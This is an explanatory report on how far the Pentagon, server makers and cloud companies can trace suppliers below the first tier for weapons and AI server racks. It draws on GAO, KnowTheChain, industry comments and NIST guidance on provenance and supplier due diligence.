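The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, studied how much the Pentagon knows about its suppliers. Its report, *Defense Industrial Base* (2025), cites a Pentagon estimate of more than 200,000 suppliers. GAO analysed purchasing records from fiscal years 2020 to 2024, read planning documents and interviewed officials. Those officials provided most of the figures on how far the Pentagon's knowledge of its supply chain extends, and GAO warns that its examples do not represent all weapons.

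The federal procurement database records a single country of origin for a product and whether its final manufacture took place in the United States, but not where its components came from. A product made in the United States generally counts as American if domestic components account for more than 60% of total component cost, or more than 65% for deliveries from 2024 to 2028.

The Pentagon had 115 active contracts for the F-35 fighter jet in this period, and the database lists the United States as the origin for 114 of them. The jet's maker, Lockheed Martin, found Chinese magnets in some of the jets. The records may still be correct, because a few magnets make up a tiny part of an F-35's cost.

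Defense Daily's *GAO Finds DoD Has Not Identified Lower-Tier Suppliers* reports that a third-tier supplier told Honeywell that a fifth-tier supplier had used a Chinese alloy of cobalt and samarium in magnets for a pump Honeywell made for the F-35. Honeywell then told Lockheed Martin. The Pentagon's contract management agency informed the F-35 programme on August 19, 2022, and the Pentagon temporarily stopped taking deliveries.

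Lockheed Martin later reported prohibited magnets again, in 2023 and 2024 according to GAO's main text, though a footnote dates the first of these disclosures to 2022. One official said production stopped for six months in both 2023 and 2024, and that the Pentagon stopped paying the contractor during those periods. The Pentagon concluded that the magnets posed no safety risk and issued two waivers to accept the aircraft. According to GAO, the Pentagon might never have known about the magnets if Lockheed Martin had not told it.

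Pentagon officials found another Chinese link when they visited the factory and noticed that robotic arms on the assembly line came from a German manufacturer that a Chinese company had since bought. Even a complete parts list for the aircraft would have left out the arms, because they were production equipment.

### Two tiers down, then very little

In 2020, the Pentagon began building a tool called SCREEn to trace the F-35's suppliers. By April 2025, it had country-of-origin data on the first- and second-tier suppliers for 30,000 of the aircraft's roughly 40,000 parts. Officials estimated that they had this data for less than 10% of the suppliers of components and raw materials for those parts. The first figure is a share of parts and the second a share of suppliers, so they can't be used to calculate an exact rate of decline, but the drop is clearly steep.

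GAO counts tiers from the main contractor rather than the buyer. For a datacenter operator that buys through an OEM, the chip designer would be in GAO's second tier and the foundry in its third, where the Pentagon has hardly any data.

The Pentagon's other efforts met similar limits:

| Effort | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon-wide mapping project | 732 weapon systems and programmes | Generally the main contractor and two tiers below it |
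| Defense Logistics Agency survey | 63 suppliers of aviation parts, clothing and other goods | 37 agreed to take part, but only 5 had given complete answers |
| Army model of ammunition suppliers | The ammunition industry | Several Chinese sources for 155 mm shells |
| Air Force assessment | Three commercial tools that infer supplier links from public and trade records | Results 60 to 70% accurate |

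The mapping project shows that a partial trace can mislead. For the MQ-9 Reaper drone, it identified the main contractor and three tiers of suppliers, mostly in the United States with some in Europe. A separate, deeper investigation then found Chinese involvement further down the supply chain, though there had been no sign of it in the first three tiers.

The Army knew more about its ammunition because the Pentagon develops the designs and owns the data rights. By contrast, the logistics agency had to rely on suppliers' goodwill, and several refused to answer, partly because no contract required them to.

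Altana, a company that sells supply-chain analysis, told Defense Daily that nearly four in ten imports by the American defence industry are exposed to Chinese or Russian suppliers at the third tier or beyond. This estimate is weaker evidence than a supplier's own records, because Altana has a commercial interest in the problem and its software has to infer many of the links.

GAO recommended that the Pentagon set resources, priorities and deadlines for sharing supply-chain data, put one organisation in charge of adopting good commercial practices, and test contract terms that require origin data. The Pentagon accepted all three recommendations. GAO lists them as open, and in January 2026 the Pentagon said it expected to finish by June.

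In July 2026, President Trump directed the Pentagon to require an indentured bill of materials, reaching back to raw materials, from contractors at every tier of critical supply chains (White House, *Securing America's Defense Supply Chains and Ensuring Domestic Acquisition of Critical Materials*, 2026). Contractors would also have to assess their suppliers for foreign ownership, financial weakness and manufacturing risks, according to Renshaw's *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules* (2026).

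The Pentagon has until mid-January 2027 to write the guidance and must issue regulations within 90 days of completing it. Until then, most of the wider duties on contractors do not apply, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Defense Supply Chains, Critical Materials* (Sopcisak, Leibham and colleagues, 2026). The order also adds to the government's existing tracking initiatives, which Caldwell (2026), in *The Pentagon Doesn't Need to Reinvent Supply Chain Transparency*, calls "an overlapping mess of reports and requirements". Caldwell argues for borrowing methods that industry groups already use.

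### What technology companies publish

Some evidence comes from companies that make servers and their chips. KnowTheChain, a project of the non-profit Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, scores companies on their efforts to prevent forced labour in their supply chains. KnowTheChain (2025) assessed 45 of the largest technology companies, which scored an average of 20 out of 100.

The benchmark measures what companies disclose. KnowTheChain's *How we work* explains that researchers start with each company's website, then give the company two months to review the findings and add information. KnowTheChain selects only listed companies, mainly by size and by how much revenue comes from their own brands. The research ran from June to December 2024, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Forced labour remains a huge risk in tech industry supply chains* (2025), so the results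 predate the newest AI racks.

KnowTheChain found these levels of disclosure about suppliers:

| What the company disclosed | Share of the 45 companies |
|---|---|
| Full list of first-tier suppliers, with names and addresses | 9% |
| At least a partial list of first-tier suppliers | 27% |
| Smelters and refiners of tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold | 73% |
| Steps to identify suppliers below the first tier by tracing parts | 4% |

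The four companies with full first-tier lists were Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), HP and Samsung. Dell and HPE are major server makers, so buyers of their machines can at least start with a public list. Only LG Electronics and Nokia described tracing parts below the first tier.

Companies were much more likely to publish the names of smelters, which may be many tiers away, than those of the suppliers they pay directly. American law requires reporting on tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, but has no matching rule for a company's whole supplier list. A company must know its direct suppliers to pay them, so a missing first-tier list is a sign that it is withholding the names. Below the first tier, a missing list could also mean that the company doesn't know who its suppliers are.

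Published smelter lists can make companies look better informed than they are. The companies relied heavily on what suppliers told them and could not confirm which of the listed smelters supplied them. KnowTheChain also cites a GAO estimate that 62% of companies reporting on these metals for 2023 could not identify where the minerals came from.

KnowTheChain's *ICT Benchmark Company Scorecard 2025* (2025) gives HPE 80 points for traceability and risk assessment, the highest of any company, against an average of 21. The scorecard gives AMD 36 points in the same category and credits it with a partial supplier list. Companies earn these points for describing their methods, so HPE's 80 does not mean that it can trace 80% of a server.

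NVIDIA scored 11 for its forced-labour efforts as a whole. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NVIDIA Corporation* shows a score of 31 in 2020. The drop doesn't establish that the company has lost track of its suppliers, because the overall score also depends on purchasing practices and help for mistreated workers. NVIDIA's own count of factory sites suggests that it has supplier records it doesn't publish.

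### Applying the findings to AI servers

None of these studies traced an AI server. The Commerce survey included technology hardware, but its headline percentages combine that hardware with cars, medical equipment and other products. KnowTheChain covered server makers, but it examined their public statements. Neither reports how often cloud companies can identify the parts in their racks.

The Commerce findings apply best to a rack's small chips. American chip suppliers in the survey used Chinese-owned foundries disproportionately for analogue chips, simple components such as single transistors, and optoelectronic parts such as lasers. Analogue chips made up 58% of these suppliers' production at Chinese-owned foundries, compared with about 40% of their production worldwide. AI racks use such parts in their power converters and optical links, and the Vera Rubin parts list still has no maker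 listed for the converters.

The same findings are little help with the GPUs and their memory, which are advanced chips from a few well-known manufacturers and so fall outside a survey of mature-node chips. For the same reason, the probability formula does not apply to NVIDIA's count of nearly 1,300 chips.

A better calculation would start with the number of different mature-node parts. Suppose, for illustration, that a superchip board had 50 of them and that the 2.8% rate applied to each. The chance of at least one Chinese-made part would be about 76%. If all 36 boards in the rack used parts from the same foundries, the chance for the rack would also be about 76%. Treating the 1,800 chips as independent would wrongly make a Chinese-made part seem nearly certain. If the board maker bought the same part from several foundries, the chance would be between 76% and near certainty.

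The F-35 figures are harder to apply to datacenters. Its contractors had a legal reason to report Chinese magnets, while a commercial datacenter operator may have no equivalent rule for most parts. In the Commerce survey, companies were also more certain whether their products for the US government contained Chinese-made chips than whether their products overall did. This suggests that an ordinary server buyer could know less than the Pentagon.

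The largest cloud companies may know more. Many design some of their own modules, so their position is closer to the Army's with its ammunition than to that of a buyer of finished products. They also buy in much greater volume. Only 2.3% of the chip content in the Commerce survey went into US government supply chains, so the government was a minor customer for most of these chips. A small operator with a few standard racks has neither the designs nor the buying power.

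Country-of-origin records may not show where a server's components were made. Under the procurement rules GAO describes, a commercial off-the-shelf product made in the United States can count as domestic without meeting the threshold for American components. A server that qualifies could therefore be listed in the federal database as American even if every chip inside it came from abroad.

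## Why equipment makers do not know their suppliers' suppliers

An OEM can only find out who supplies its suppliers by asking them, and they may not know or may not want to answer. A voltage regulator beside a server's processors is a good part to trace.

The American company Monolithic Power Systems designs voltage regulator chips. According to its *Form 10-K* for 2025, servers, workstations and AI systems brought in 25% of its revenue. An OEM might sell a server that an ODM built with one of these regulators on the board.

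### Contracts, invoices and databases

The OEM has a contract with the ODM, and the ODM obtains the regulator. Neither Monolithic Power nor the foundry that made the chip is obliged to answer the OEM's questions. NDIA, the trade association for American defence contractors, told procurement officials in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2024) that companies typically have contracts only with their first-tier suppliers and so cannot see beyond them. It added that commercial buyers do not normally track or request the origin of chips. NDIA was commenting on a planned federal ban on certain Chinese chips. The ban would be costly for its members, so NDIA had a reason to stress the difficulty, but the Commerce survey of mature-node chips supports its point.

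The ODM may not buy from the chip's designer either. Monolithic Power sells mainly through distributors and resellers, and three distributors accounted for 54% of its revenue in 2025. Its engineers help customers design its chips into products, but the orders usually go through another company. The ODM's engineers may therefore know Monolithic Power well even though the ODM's invoices come from a distributor. The OEM pays the ODM for a finished board and never receives the invoices for the parts.

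One company told the Bureau of Industry and Security that, because of distributors, it might not be the "Buyer of Record" for many of its components. It also said its systems might lack the data to track details such as a chip's wafer size and materials. Such a purchasing database probably has no field for the foundry or the smelter. Even if the ODM emailed the foundry's name, the OEM's buyer might have to put it in a comment box, where nobody could search for it later.

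### One part number, several origins

Monolithic Power owns no foundries and contracts with ones in China, Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore. Subcontractors package its chips in China, Taiwan, Malaysia and South Korea. Its full product range could therefore involve up to 16 pairings of fabrication country and packaging country, although any one chip may use only one of them. The company knows which foundries it uses, because it installs its own process technology on their equipment, but its description of its manufacturing gives only the countries and not the foundries' names.

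Inspecting the regulator or checking its part number may not reveal which foundry made it. American chip suppliers told the Bureau of Industry and Security that they also used other foundries for 41% of the chips that Chinese-owned foundries made for them, so two regulators with the same part number could come from different countries. For another 31%, no other foundry was available, so anyone with the supplier's list could work out the origin from the part number alone.

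Computer makers also vary their parts deliberately, so that one shortage does not stop production. According to *The Next Security Frontier* (2020), by Intel and the bank Goldman Sachs, a typical supply chain has several sources for every significant component, and a factory fire or a pandemic may force an OEM to substitute parts. Engineers approve several makers for one line of the parts list, and the factory uses whichever part it has. A board with 20 such lines and two approved makers for each can be built in 2^20 ways, or just over a million, from the same parts list. To find out which version a customer received, the OEM needs a record of what the factory fitted to that batch.

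The list of approved makers can keep changing until shortly before production. In March 2026, Wang reported in *Vera Rubin compute tray design unfinalized as Nvidia pushes supply diversification* that NVIDIA had not settled the tray's design, though mass production was due in the third quarter.

Batch records do not help if a factory mixes its stock. NDIA points out that companies which buy identical components from several vendors and store them together cannot tell which vendor's components went into a given product. If a factory keeps two makers' capacitors under one stock number, for example, its records show how many it used but not whose. Refiners also mix their sources when they melt material from several mines together. In these cases the information no longer exists, so nobody is withholding it.

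### What a company risks by asking or answering

Suppose an ODM buys a cold plate for $200 and charges the OEM $260 for it. If the OEM learned who made the cold plate, it could ask that company for a quote and save some of the $60 markup. So the ODM has a good reason not to share the name, even if nothing is wrong with the cold plate or its maker.

Chip companies also treat the identity of their materials suppliers and other vendors as sensitive information or intellectual property, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Comments on Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024). The association warns that a customer who learned which outside firms helped design a chip could poach the supplier's engineers and develop a replacement. This is plausible in AI hardware, where several of the largest customers for processors also develop their own. Suppliers also hesitate to share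 their vendors' names with distributors, who may serve the suppliers' direct competitors.

The OEM may have its own reasons not to ask. An earlier American ban on Chinese telecommunications equipment requires contractors to make a "reasonable inquiry". This inquiry covers "any information in the entity's possession" and does not have to include an audit, so a contractor that has never questioned its suppliers has very little to review.

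The FAR Council, which writes US federal purchasing rules, proposed stricter requirements for chips in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). Contractors that could not confirm a product was free of banned chips would have to ask their suppliers. But once they identified a banned chip or had reason to suspect one, they would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department might also publish other companies' certifications. Contractors could rely on these unless they had reason to doubt them, and asking a supplier another question could give them that reason.

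The proposal tries to reduce this incentive by protecting a contractor from civil liability if it promptly reports a banned chip in a product that another company made. For a product it made or assembled itself, the contractor would also need to make a documented effort to find and remove such chips. This should make companies less afraid of being sued for what they find, but they may still have to redesign a board, replace stock and explain the problem to their customers.

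An OEM that does ask its suppliers who supplies them may be unable to make them answer. Its usual threat is to buy elsewhere, but the Semiconductor Industry Association says that qualifying and producing an alternative can take three to four years for some complex products. It also says that changing a process and requalifying a chip costs a chip company between $100,000 and $10 million. Given these delays and costs, a small server maker that buys a few thousand regulators through a distributor cannot convincingly threaten to switch. Even the largest buyers would struggle to put pressure on Ajinomoto, the dominant maker of resin film for chip packages.

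### Whether OEMs could find out if they tried

OEMs might not know their sub-tier suppliers because they are unable to find out, or because it is cheaper not to. Toyota's experience after the March 2011 earthquake and tsunami helps test these explanations, because Toyota is a very large manufacturer and the disaster gave it a strong reason to find out.

The Japan Times (2019) reports that Toyota took weeks to confirm the earthquake damage to its suppliers and had to cut production for months. The company then began mapping its supply chain. According to Automotive Logistics' *Toyota promises stronger supply chain by autumn*, written a year after the earthquake, Toyota had identified the supply chains of about half of its 500 first-tier suppliers in Japan, which gave it a map of 1,500 sites. It found about 300 companies in at-risk locations that were the only source of a component, and together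 they accounted for almost 1,000 parts. SCDigest's *Supply Chain News Bites* adds that the mapping took nearly a year and revealed hundreds of risks Toyota had not known about.

Toyota could therefore have learned much of this before the earthquake. Its first-tier suppliers had the information, and the company collected it once the harm from not having it became obvious. When a strong earthquake hit Niigata in June 2019, Toyota needed only half a day to confirm that its parts suppliers had suffered no damage. This case was easier because there was no damage to trace, but the improvement from weeks to hours is still large.

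The other half of the first-tier suppliers refused to name their own suppliers, saying that it would endanger their competitive position. Toyota, one of the world's largest carmakers, was asking after a national disaster and still had to accept a promise that they could recover within two weeks. A server OEM with less buying power and no recent disaster would probably get fewer answers.

OEMs could learn much more about their second tier than they do, but they could not learn everything just by deciding to. Below that tier, they depend on companies that often have the information and prefer to keep it. In a letter objecting to handing over this information, the Semiconductor Industry Association says chip companies closely track their suppliers of parts, equipment and materials. The information is impossible to find only where stock has been mixed or records are missing. Better record-keeping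 would fix that for future servers, but not for those already in the datacenter.

### How partial answers multiply

Suppose that, at each step down the chain, a buyer learns the names of a share *q* of the suppliers. It knows *q* of tier one. It learns about tier two only through the tier-one suppliers it knows, so it knows *q* × *q* of tier two, and in general:

coverage at tier *k* = *q*^*k*

| Tier | 80% named at each step | 50% named at each step |
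|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 2 | 64% | 25% |
| 3 | 51% | 13% |
| 4 | 41% | 6% |
| 5 | 33% | 3% |
| 6 | 26% | 2% |

To know 90% of its fourth-tier suppliers, a buyer would need to learn about 97% of the supplier names at each step down the chain. The glass-cloth maker Nittobo was two tiers further down, in the sixth tier, in the earlier example of an operator buying a Vera Rubin rack through an OEM.

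The formula allows for gaps in tier one, which can occur when the buyer has recorded the distributor instead of the manufacturer. A buyer that knows its whole first tier can leave out one factor of *q*. It would then know 51% of tier four if each supplier named 80% of its own suppliers, or 13% if each named half.

*Measuring the Input Rank in Global Supply Networks* (2020) models the same effect by assuming that a producer observes only a share χ of the transactions in its supply network. The model multiplies the weight of each link by χ, so the weight of a path of *k* links is multiplied by χ^*k*. As χ falls, nearby suppliers rank higher relative to distant ones. A server maker with poor information could therefore miss some suppliers and also misjudge which matter most, for example by worrying about its board assembler when it might be overlooking the company that makes the glass yarn.

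In practice, disclosure is less regular than in the formula. Toyota's cooperative suppliers revealed the structure of their supply chains, which may have covered several tiers at once. If so, Toyota's coverage would have stayed closer to half at lower tiers instead of halving at each one. The Pentagon's F-35 data, however, show a steep drop below the second tier. The formula probably overestimates coverage of deep tiers, because suppliers there have less reason to answer a company they have never dealt with.

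A supplier is easier to find when more than one route leads to it. If two independent routes lead to the same fourth-tier foundry and the OEM has a 41% chance of tracing each one, it has a 65% chance of finding the foundry. But it might still miss how many of its parts depend on that foundry. *Helicase* (2026), a paper on mapping supply chains with AI agents, describes such dependencies as the result of interactions that no single company fully observes. Two regulator designers may use the same foundry without knowing it, and the OEM would discover the overlap only if both designers answered and someone compared the answers.

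### Choosing the supplier's supplier

An OEM can avoid some of the need to ask its suppliers who supplies them by choosing those lower-tier suppliers itself, a practice called directed sourcing. *Three Essays on Theorizing Supply Chain-Make Versus Supply Chain-Buy* (Chae, 2017) points out that a company buying a product must also decide whether to make the sourcing decisions for the lower tiers in-house or leave them to its supplier.

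An OEM might choose a connector for a server, agree a price with its maker and require the ODM to buy it from that company. The OEM then knows who makes the connector and can question that company during the negotiations. If the OEM knows all of tier one and chooses all of tier two, its coverage of tier four is *q*² instead of *q*³. That raises coverage from 51% to 64% at 80% disclosure (*q* = 0.8), and from 13% to 25% at 50% disclosure.

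Directed sourcing requires the OEM to have people who choose and negotiate for parts that the ODM would otherwise handle, and the ODM can blame the OEM if a chosen part arrives late or fails. Most OEMs would therefore use it only for the parts they care about most. It also covers only the suppliers the OEM chooses, so the OEM would still have to ask the connector maker where it gets its metal and who does its plating.

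Researchers who study supply networks face the same secrecy as OEMs. *Reconstructing supply networks* (2023) notes that companies do not disclose their suppliers because the information is commercially sensitive, and it reviews methods for inferring who supplies whom. Tracing a product tier by tier is possible but slow. In *Unveiling the structure of supply networks* (2002), Choi and Hong mapped the complete supply networks for the centre console, the unit between a car's front seats, at Honda, Acura and DaimlerChrysler. According to SCDigest, mapping Honda's network took Choi three years. Choi and Hong had a research grant and the cooperation of the carmakers and many of their suppliers, which an OEM cannot count on. A superchip board has 17,000 components, so tracing one by the same method would be a much bigger job, even with today's software.

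*The Interplay of Network Architecture and Performance in Supply Chains* (2025), a larger study of how much influence OEMs have over their suppliers' choices, covers 153 supply networks in South Korea's car and electronics industries. Each network is for a single component, and together they include 1,852 companies, or about 12 per component, although the researchers limited the size and depth of the networks they collected. In one network, a consumer electronics maker had three first-tier, five second-tier and four third-tier suppliers. An OEM could reasonably contact a dozen companies about one important part, but not about every part in a rack.

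The study found that performance suffered when personal relationships in the network centred on a few companies, but suffered less when the OEM had more influence over supplier selection. It argues that OEMs can use this influence to govern distant suppliers they would otherwise find hard to monitor. However, it measured cost, quality, delivery, flexibility and innovation, not how many suppliers the OEM could name. The data may also date from 2013 or earlier, since Kim (2013), in *Three Essays on Supply Network Architecture*, likewise analysed 153 component-level networks. The case that directed sourcing improves visibility rests mainly on the logic that an OEM has to know who a supplier is to choose it.

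### How far cloud companies can see

Cloud companies that design their own servers should be able to see further up the supply chain than an OEM's customers can. Microsoft's cloud business, for example, treats sourcing components and manufacturing hardware as separate steps. Bitiukov also lists AI agents that the business uses to analyse and compare bills of materials, including one for the "as-maintained" bill, which normally means a parts list updated after repairs. These practices suggest that Microsoft deals directly with many component makers that would be second- or third-tier suppliers to an OEM's customer.

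That tells a cloud company about one or two more tiers of suppliers for the parts it selects, but not necessarily about the foundries. A company that designs voltage regulators and withholds its foundry's name from an ODM can also withhold it from Microsoft, although refusing such a large customer is riskier.

The advantage is smaller for NVIDIA's newest racks. Chu and colleagues report that NVIDIA has taken more control of the tray and rack design for Vera Rubin, leaving the largest cloud companies much less room to customise it. Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* describes a reported plan for NVIDIA to deliver complete trays, which could account for about 90% of a server's cost. Under this plan, ODMs and cloud companies would no longer design the circuit boards or the cooling. TrendForce reports that when analysts raised this possibility in November 2025,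 Wistron said it continued to handle the work. The same factories may therefore still assemble the trays while NVIDIA chooses more of the parts.

In that arrangement, NVIDIA does the directed sourcing and has the detailed parts list. Even a cloud company that designs its own replacement for the BlueField-4 module would have to ask NVIDIA about the superchip boards in the same tray, just as a much smaller customer would.

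## What NIST SP 800-161 and SP 1326 ask buyers to trace

A buyer asking NVIDIA or an OEM for a parts list must first decide what to ask for and how far down the supply chain to trace. Two NIST Special Publications address both questions. SP 800-161 is a long guide to managing security risk across an organisation's whole supply chain, and SP 1326 is a short guide to researching one supplier or product.

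*Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations* (Boyens, Smith and colleagues, 2022) is Revision 1 of SP 800-161, the current version. In November 2024, NIST published a new edition with what it calls an errata update, which clarified points about software parts lists and corrected some numbering. Private companies may follow the guide voluntarily, but binding duties to trace come from laws and contracts.

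The guide covers cybersecurity and leaves out many other supply-chain risks, but cybersecurity alone is a reason to look below the first tier of suppliers. In one of the guide's opening examples, a manufacturer runs short of critical components because ransomware has hit a supplier three tiers down.

### Levels inside the buyer, tiers outside it

SP 800-161 divides the work among three levels of the buyer's own organisation:

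| Level | Who works at it | Example for a datacenter operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1, enterprise | Senior leaders | Decide which countries and suppliers are too risky |
| 2, mission and business process | Managers of a line of business | Set the rules for all servers bought for an AI training service |
| 3, operational | People who build and run one system | Write the supply-chain plan for one cluster of racks |

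These levels are easy to confuse with supply-chain tiers, especially because NIST's *C-SCRM Fact Sheet* (2026) calls them "tiers". (C-SCRM stands for cybersecurity supply chain risk management.) The fact sheet's third tier is the organisation's own information systems, whereas the third tier in the supply chain of an operator that buys through an OEM is the chip designer. A contract or audit plan that uses the term "Tier 3" should therefore specify which meaning applies.

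NIST SP 800-161 assigns provenance to Levels 2 and 3, so the managers of a service and the people who run its servers have to keep the records. Senior leaders decide how much risk the organisation will accept.

### SR-4, the provenance control

A control is a safeguard that an organisation can adopt. SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, is NIST's full catalogue of controls, and SP 800-161 adds supply-chain advice to it.

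Cloudaware's *SR-4 Provenance* reproduces the text of SR-4, the provenance control. The control tells an organisation to "Document, monitor, and maintain valid provenance", followed by a blank where the organisation lists the systems, components and data it wants to cover. An operator could write "all AI servers" or "the GPUs and management controllers in all AI servers", and the amount of work would be very different.

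SR-4 also has four optional enhancements. The examples in this table apply them to a server's baseboard management controller.

| Control | What the organisation does | Example for the management controller |
|---|---|---|
| SR-4 | Keeps a valid provenance record | Records the designer, foundry, packager and firmware loader |
| SR-4(1), identity | Gives unique identifiers to chosen companies, processes and people | Identifies the site and the team that load the firmware |
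| SR-4(2), track and trace | Gives unique identifiers to chosen systems and critical components | Logs the controller's serial number at each handover |
| SR-4(3), genuine and not altered | Checks that the item is authentic and unchanged | Compares the firmware with the maker's signed copy |
| SR-4(4), pedigree | Validates the item's composition and provenance | Checks the foundry's production records against the part |

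The first two enhancements, as worded in Cloudaware's *SR-4(1) Provenance* and *SR-4(2) Provenance*, leave more blanks for the organisation to fill. Tracking also doesn't prove that a part is genuine. If someone logged a counterfeit chip's serial number in five warehouses, those records would establish only that the same counterfeit passed through all five. The pedigree enhancement addresses this by validating the supplier's claims, according to NIST's explanation, which myctrl.tools reproduces.

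The provenance record needs upkeep after delivery. NIST's discussion of SR-4, in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SR-04*, recommends procedures for deciding who creates and maintains provenance records, transferring them between organisations and preventing unauthorised changes. For example, if a technician replaces a failed management module two years after installation, somebody has to enter the new module's origin, or the record will still list the part that was removed.

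SP 800-161 adds little to SR-4 for hardware. One sentence asks for provenance records on systems, components and data throughout their lives, and most of the rest concerns software bills of materials. SP 800-161 warns that an organisation unable to take in, analyse and act on a software bill of materials will probably not become more secure by having one. The same applies to a list of hardware components.

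Buyers also have trouble getting the information. NIST's September bulletin, *Finalized Manufacturing Supply Chain Traceability Meta-Framework* (2026), acknowledges that organisations following SP 800-53 "struggle to obtain the pedigree and provenance needed" to meet their goals. To address this, NIST proposes the system of linked records by Pease and colleagues, which still depends on suppliers taking part.

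### From supplier review to risk assessment

For SR-6, the control for reviewing suppliers, SP 800-161 suggests considering any information that bears on a supplier's security, integrity, resilience, quality, trustworthiness or authenticity. It recommends judging every supplier against the same core factors, so that an operator can compare two OEMs or compare one OEM's record from year to year. The reviewer should also document the sources and consider how complete and accurate they are.

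Another control, RA-3(1), covers the supply-chain risk assessment, which looks at the danger a supplier poses to a particular system. In the October 2024 draft of SP 1326, due diligence comes first and informs the SR-6 review. The risk assessment then draws on that review and on an analysis of how critical the system and the supplier are.

NIST treats risk as the likelihood that a threat will exploit a vulnerability and cause an impact. A buyer researching the management controller might find that a little-known contractor loads its firmware, which is a possible threat, and that the firmware's developer is slow to fix security flaws, which is a vulnerability. The impact depends on where the buyer uses the controller. A compromised controller in an isolated test machine might set work back a day, while the same controller in a cluster that serves thousands of customers could expose all their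 data. The buyer has to work out the impact from its own systems, because research on the supplier can't reveal it.

### Passing requirements down the chain

A flow-down clause is a contract term that requires a supplier to impose a duty on its own suppliers. Under SR-3(3), NIST SP 800-161 recommends that buyers require their main contractors to adopt the control and pass it to "relevant sub-tier contractors". The buyer decides which sub-tier contractors are relevant.

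An appendix marks the controls that should flow down. Many of them concern how a supplier runs its own computers, such as account management, event logging and training for security incidents. The list also includes an inventory of system components and, according to the guidance on inspection, checks for tampering. But the guidance under SR-4 does not repeat the instruction to flow the requirement down. A buyer that wants the name of a foundry should therefore ask for it explicitly in the contract, because a general clause about NIST controls may improve only the supplier's own computer security.

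SR-3(3) also recommends researching a supplier's upstream dependencies before signing, with "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers" as examples. This numbering usually counts a direct supplier as a third party, so fourth and fifth parties are in the second and third tiers. For an operator that buys through an OEM, those are the ODM and the chip designer. The foundry is one tier beyond these examples, but the recommendation sets no limit on how far upstream to research.

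How much a buyer can demand depends on whether it is buying custom work or a commercial product. A company that builds a system to order works under a detailed contract, so it can probably agree to extra controls, including some that it passes on to its own suppliers. A commercial supplier designs for a global market, so SP 800-161 mainly advises the buyer to research the product, talk to the supplier where possible and decide whether the product is suitable. A cloud company that designs its own server modules can negotiate as a customer for custom work. A company that orders four standard racks is buying a commercial product, and the OEM may refuse to agree to extra controls.

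### Cost, and who gets the most scrutiny

Boyens and colleagues accept that supply-chain controls take money and staff. Suppliers may also raise their prices if a buyer wants more testing or documentation, especially for general-purpose products not tailored to the buyer's security needs. A standard AI rack is such a product. They therefore recommend weighing the cost of each control against the risk of doing without it. Before extending requirements further upstream, the buyer should consider what is "feasible and cost-effective".

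Buyers can save money by accepting evidence the supplier already has, such as a certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. This spares both sides a new audit, although the buyer may need a fresh assessment if the supplier is developing a product it has never made before. It saves little in tracing, because an OEM's ISO 27001 certificate covers how the company protects information and does not identify the foundry that made the management controller.

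None of these passages gives a cost figure. The guide relies on criticality analysis to keep the work affordable. *Criticality Analysis Process Model* (NIST IR 8179) describes the method. The analyst starts with the organisation's programmes, works down through systems and subsystems to components, and then reviews the results together. At each step, the analyst assesses how much harm a failure or compromise would do. According to NIST's fact sheet, cost-effective protection requires finding the most vulnerable and most damaging components.

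Buyers then rank suppliers by criticality, which Boyens and colleagues base on the importance of the missions and systems a supplier serves and on how much the organisation relies on it. The amount the organisation spends with a supplier has no direct effect. A management controller costs very little but can take over a server, so its designer and firmware loader would rank near the top. The maker of the rack rails would rank near the bottom, even if the rails cost more.

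SP 800-161 recommends tamper protection, inspection and counterfeit scanning for critical components "at a minimum", and its control SR-4(2) calls for tracking only critical components through the supply chain. The guide also introduces a control, SR-13, for an inventory of suppliers. Each entry lists the contract's identifier, what the supplier provides, which system uses it and how critical it is. The inventory needs to cover only tier-one suppliers that may pose a cybersecurity risk.

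### SP 1326's five research categories

SP 1326 covers the first stage, the research done before a full review. NIST published the draft on October 30, 2024 and the final version on July 8, 2026 (NIST, 2026). The final version, by Boyens and colleagues, lists five research categories. The detail in the middle column of this table comes from the draft.

| Category | What the draft covers | Example question about an AI server |
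|---|---|---|
| Foreign ownership, control or influence | Government stakes, executives' ties to governments, laws that compel sharing with security services | Does a foreign government own a large share of the ODM? |
| Provenance | Where the supplier develops, makes, assembles, tests, stores and ships its products | In which country does the ODM assemble the boards? |
| Resilience, called "stability" in the draft | Financial distress, lawsuits, counterfeits, breaches of regulations, forced labour, conflict materials | Could the OEM fail before the warranty ends? |
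| Foundational cyber practices | Malware infections, exposed passwords, speed of security fixes, safe software development | How quickly does the firmware's developer fix flaws? |
| Supply chain tiers | Lower-tier suppliers, their presence on government watchlists, shared dependence on one company | Do two competing OEMs use the same substrate maker? |

The draft recommends this research for most suppliers, whether or not they are critical. Criticality analysis therefore affects how much further the buyer investigates each supplier.

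NIST's draft also divides due diligence by the type of information used. Basic due diligence is desk research using public material, such as company websites, annual reports, datasheets, online shop listings and product photos. Enhanced due diligence adds commercial data, proprietary sources and supply-chain illumination tools, which are used to infer supplier links from trade, ownership and other records.

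Enhanced due diligence is not necessarily deeper or more reliable. Monolithic Power's free annual report lists the countries of its foundries, which may be several tiers below a datacenter operator. A paid database could miss them, and the Air Force found frequent errors when it assessed such tools. In the draft's sequence, information from the supplier is first used at the SR-6 review, so a buyer can finish enhanced due diligence without asking the OEM anything.

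Basic research on origin is similarly limited. For hardware, the draft uses public information at country level, which cannot establish the origin of a part that several countries make.

### Choosing how many tiers to cover

The draft counts tiers from the end user and lets each organisation decide how many to examine. NIST says that going further down improves visibility, but that difficulty and cost "exponentially increase". The reasoning is presumably that each supplier has several suppliers of its own, so every extra tier multiplies the number of companies to research. The draft gives no data for this claim, and costs could grow more slowly if the same few companies keep appearing.

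A buyer with few suppliers has fewer companies that might appear on a watchlist, but it is more exposed if one of them stops delivering. The draft leaves each organisation to weigh these two risks.

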